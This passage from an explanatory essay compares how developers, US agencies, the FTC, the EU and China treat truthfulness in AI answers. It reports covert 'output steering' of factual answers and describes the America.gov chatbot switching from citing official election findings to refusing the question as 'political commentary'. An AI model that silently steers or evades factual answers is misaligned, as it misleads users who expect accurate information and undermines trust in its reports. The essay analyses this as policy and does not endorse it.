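| Anthropic (January 2026) | Evidence and careful reasoning | Give balance where values or unclear evidence divide informed people | Allowed where the evidence supports it |
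| xAI (2025) | Sources from all sides, with opinion in the media presumed biased | Search for every side's view | Encouraged by a general scepticism of authority |

All three texts would probably lead a model to report that economists disagree about the minimum wage. They differ more on cases like the World Health Organization's announcement in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. OpenAI's text favours reporting the organization's position along with any well-supported dissent. Anthropic's would let the model say that the evidence pointed the other way, if it could work that out. xAI's early text encouraged distrust of such announcements, which would have been right in this case but would have misled people whenever the organization was correct. A general instruction to be sceptical doesn't help a model tell these cases apart.

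### American rules for government purchases

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes its main requirements. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

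The order describes a way of reaching answers but doesn't define truth. A model that is good at scientific inquiry and at admitting uncertainty will make reasonable claims, but some of them will still be false. The quoted wording also doesn't specify which information is reliable, which is what people usually disagree about in political disputes.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. The memorandum relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies must obtain documents from sellers, such as an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model and guidance for users. They must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The sellers' documents can show how a developer built a model, but an agency needs another source to check whether an answer is true.

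The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. It consists of three templates for choosing what a seller must disclose, requesting the documents, and writing the principles into the contract. Departments must comply with the White House directives but may adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase. Harper reports that the memo suggests defining key terms in contracts. If the officials who draft the contracts have to define "truth-seeking" themselves, its meaning could vary across the armed forces.

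### The FTC's draft on accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, has proposed a policy for AI products sold to the public. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 gave the commission 90 days to describe when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The commission published a draft on 1 July 2026, almost four months late.

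The draft reasons as follows:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools that aim to give the best answer possible.
2. Consumers therefore expect the systems to aim for truth and accuracy, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the commission's view.
3. A company misleads consumers if it deliberately puts another objective ahead of accuracy without telling them.
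4. This can be deception under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

The FTC's proposed policy statement targets output steering rather than ordinary hallucinations. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the draft's example is a company that trains a language model to correct what its developers regard as "historical injustices" in a factual answer. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) adds that steering could include avoiding controversial topics or trying to limit legal exposure. A company may do these things if it tells users clearly enough to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from what users expect.

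The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has little legal force so far. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 31 July, and the Federal Register still described it as proposed at the end of August.

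Supporters can defend the draft without a full definition of truth. A company deceives customers if it trains a system to replace answers the company considers correct while still advertising the best answers possible. Internal documents could prove this deception. The FTC's announcement (2026) presents the draft as protecting people's reasonable expectations of objectivity and accuracy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) notes that Americans now use these systems for financial and legal guidance and to support medical decisions.

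Critics reply that the commission could not enforce the policy without deciding what is accurate. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite a 2004 petition about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The commission's chairman declined to act because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedias have long made bolder promises than AI companies. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*, for example, claimed to be free of any kind of bias. The commission did act in 1967 against advertisements for a book that supposedly held the answer to any health problem, but Szóka and colleagues consider that case exceptional because the claims concerned health and were easy to disprove.

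They also argue that an AI system's answers are its developer's speech, so the First Amendment prevents the government from correcting the balance of those answers. American courts have not settled this question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A joint comment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others (EFF 2026) warns that vague wording would let officials informally pressure developers to change what their systems say.

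### Whether there is a neutral baseline

The draft wrongly assumes that a system has a correct output before steering alters it. A pretrained language model repeats errors from its training text, and post-training corrects some of them, so there is no unsteered answer that one could treat as the truthful one. The law firm ZwillGen similarly argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the commission misunderstands both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

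A change that a developer makes for fairness may also improve accuracy. Suppose a lender's system predicts who will miss payments, but its training records wrongly list many people in one neighbourhood as having missed them. Correcting for these errors would treat the neighbourhood more fairly and improve the predictions. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the commission's claim that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. Fairness and accuracy do conflict in other cases, and only comparing the predictions with what actually happened can show whether they do.

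The executive order was meant to address state laws, and the FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law. The FTC says this law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological reasons. Moriarty replies that the original law required measures against discrimination and did not expressly require ideological bias, and that Colorado has since replaced it.

Steering a system can be deceptive even if there is no neutral baseline to compare it with. It is deceptive, for example, if a developer's records show that it knew the right date of a battle and trained its system to give another. The draft's footnote concedes that the exact line "may be difficult to draw", but says that forcing a system to put one ideological objective above everything else crosses it. These examples cover extreme cases, but they are little help with a question like the minimum wage, where a developer has to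 choose how much space to give each side.

### The European Union and China

The European Union has no general rule that chatbots must tell the truth. Its AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which their instructions must state. Data protection law is stricter about personal data, which it requires to be accurate. In 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a complaint that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure, the same kind of error that DeepSeek-V3 made about Adam Kalai. A birth certificate can settle such a case, so the rule can be applied without a general definition of truth.

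In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final measures, in force since August 2023, instead require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. This replaces a requirement of truth with one of care, as Evans and colleagues did when they focused on negligent falsehoods. But the measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so a provider may have to meet a political standard even when the evidence supports an answer that conflicts with it.

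### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that answers questions about government. That day, someone asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Trump wrongly claims to have won. The chatbot replied that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the chatbot generally based its answers on government records, even when these contradicted the president.

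The next day the chatbot answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But it still cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index to contradict Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under President Biden.

Nobody has publicly established why the election answer changed. Someone may have edited the chatbot's instructions or added a filter for elections, or an update may have changed the answer by accident. Language models can also answer the same question differently by chance. The White House told American media only that it would keep updating the site to provide the most accurate and reliable information. The inflation answer remained, which is some evidence against a general instruction to protect the president's claims but is compatible with a filter on elections.

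The rules differ on the refusal. Evans and colleagues would almost always let a system stay silent, so the refusal is not a negligent falsehood by their standard. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, it could count as steering. The executive order of July 2025 requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, but the quoted wording doesn't cover refusals. The question about fraud was factual by the Pew Research Center's definition, since evidence could settle it, so "political commentary" was the wrong description. The FTC's draft treats undisclosed avoidance of controversial topics as possible deception, but it concerns companies that market AI systems, not a government website.

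The original answer also shows that a government chatbot is likely to use official assessments as its ground truth. The chatbot reported what those assessments had found, which is easy to verify and was good evidence about the election. If a later administration published a different assessment, a chatbot that relied on the newest official record could change its answer even though the facts about 2020 had not changed. A dated public record of the chatbot's instructions, like the one xAI publishes for Grok, would help show whether someone had deliberately changed the answer.
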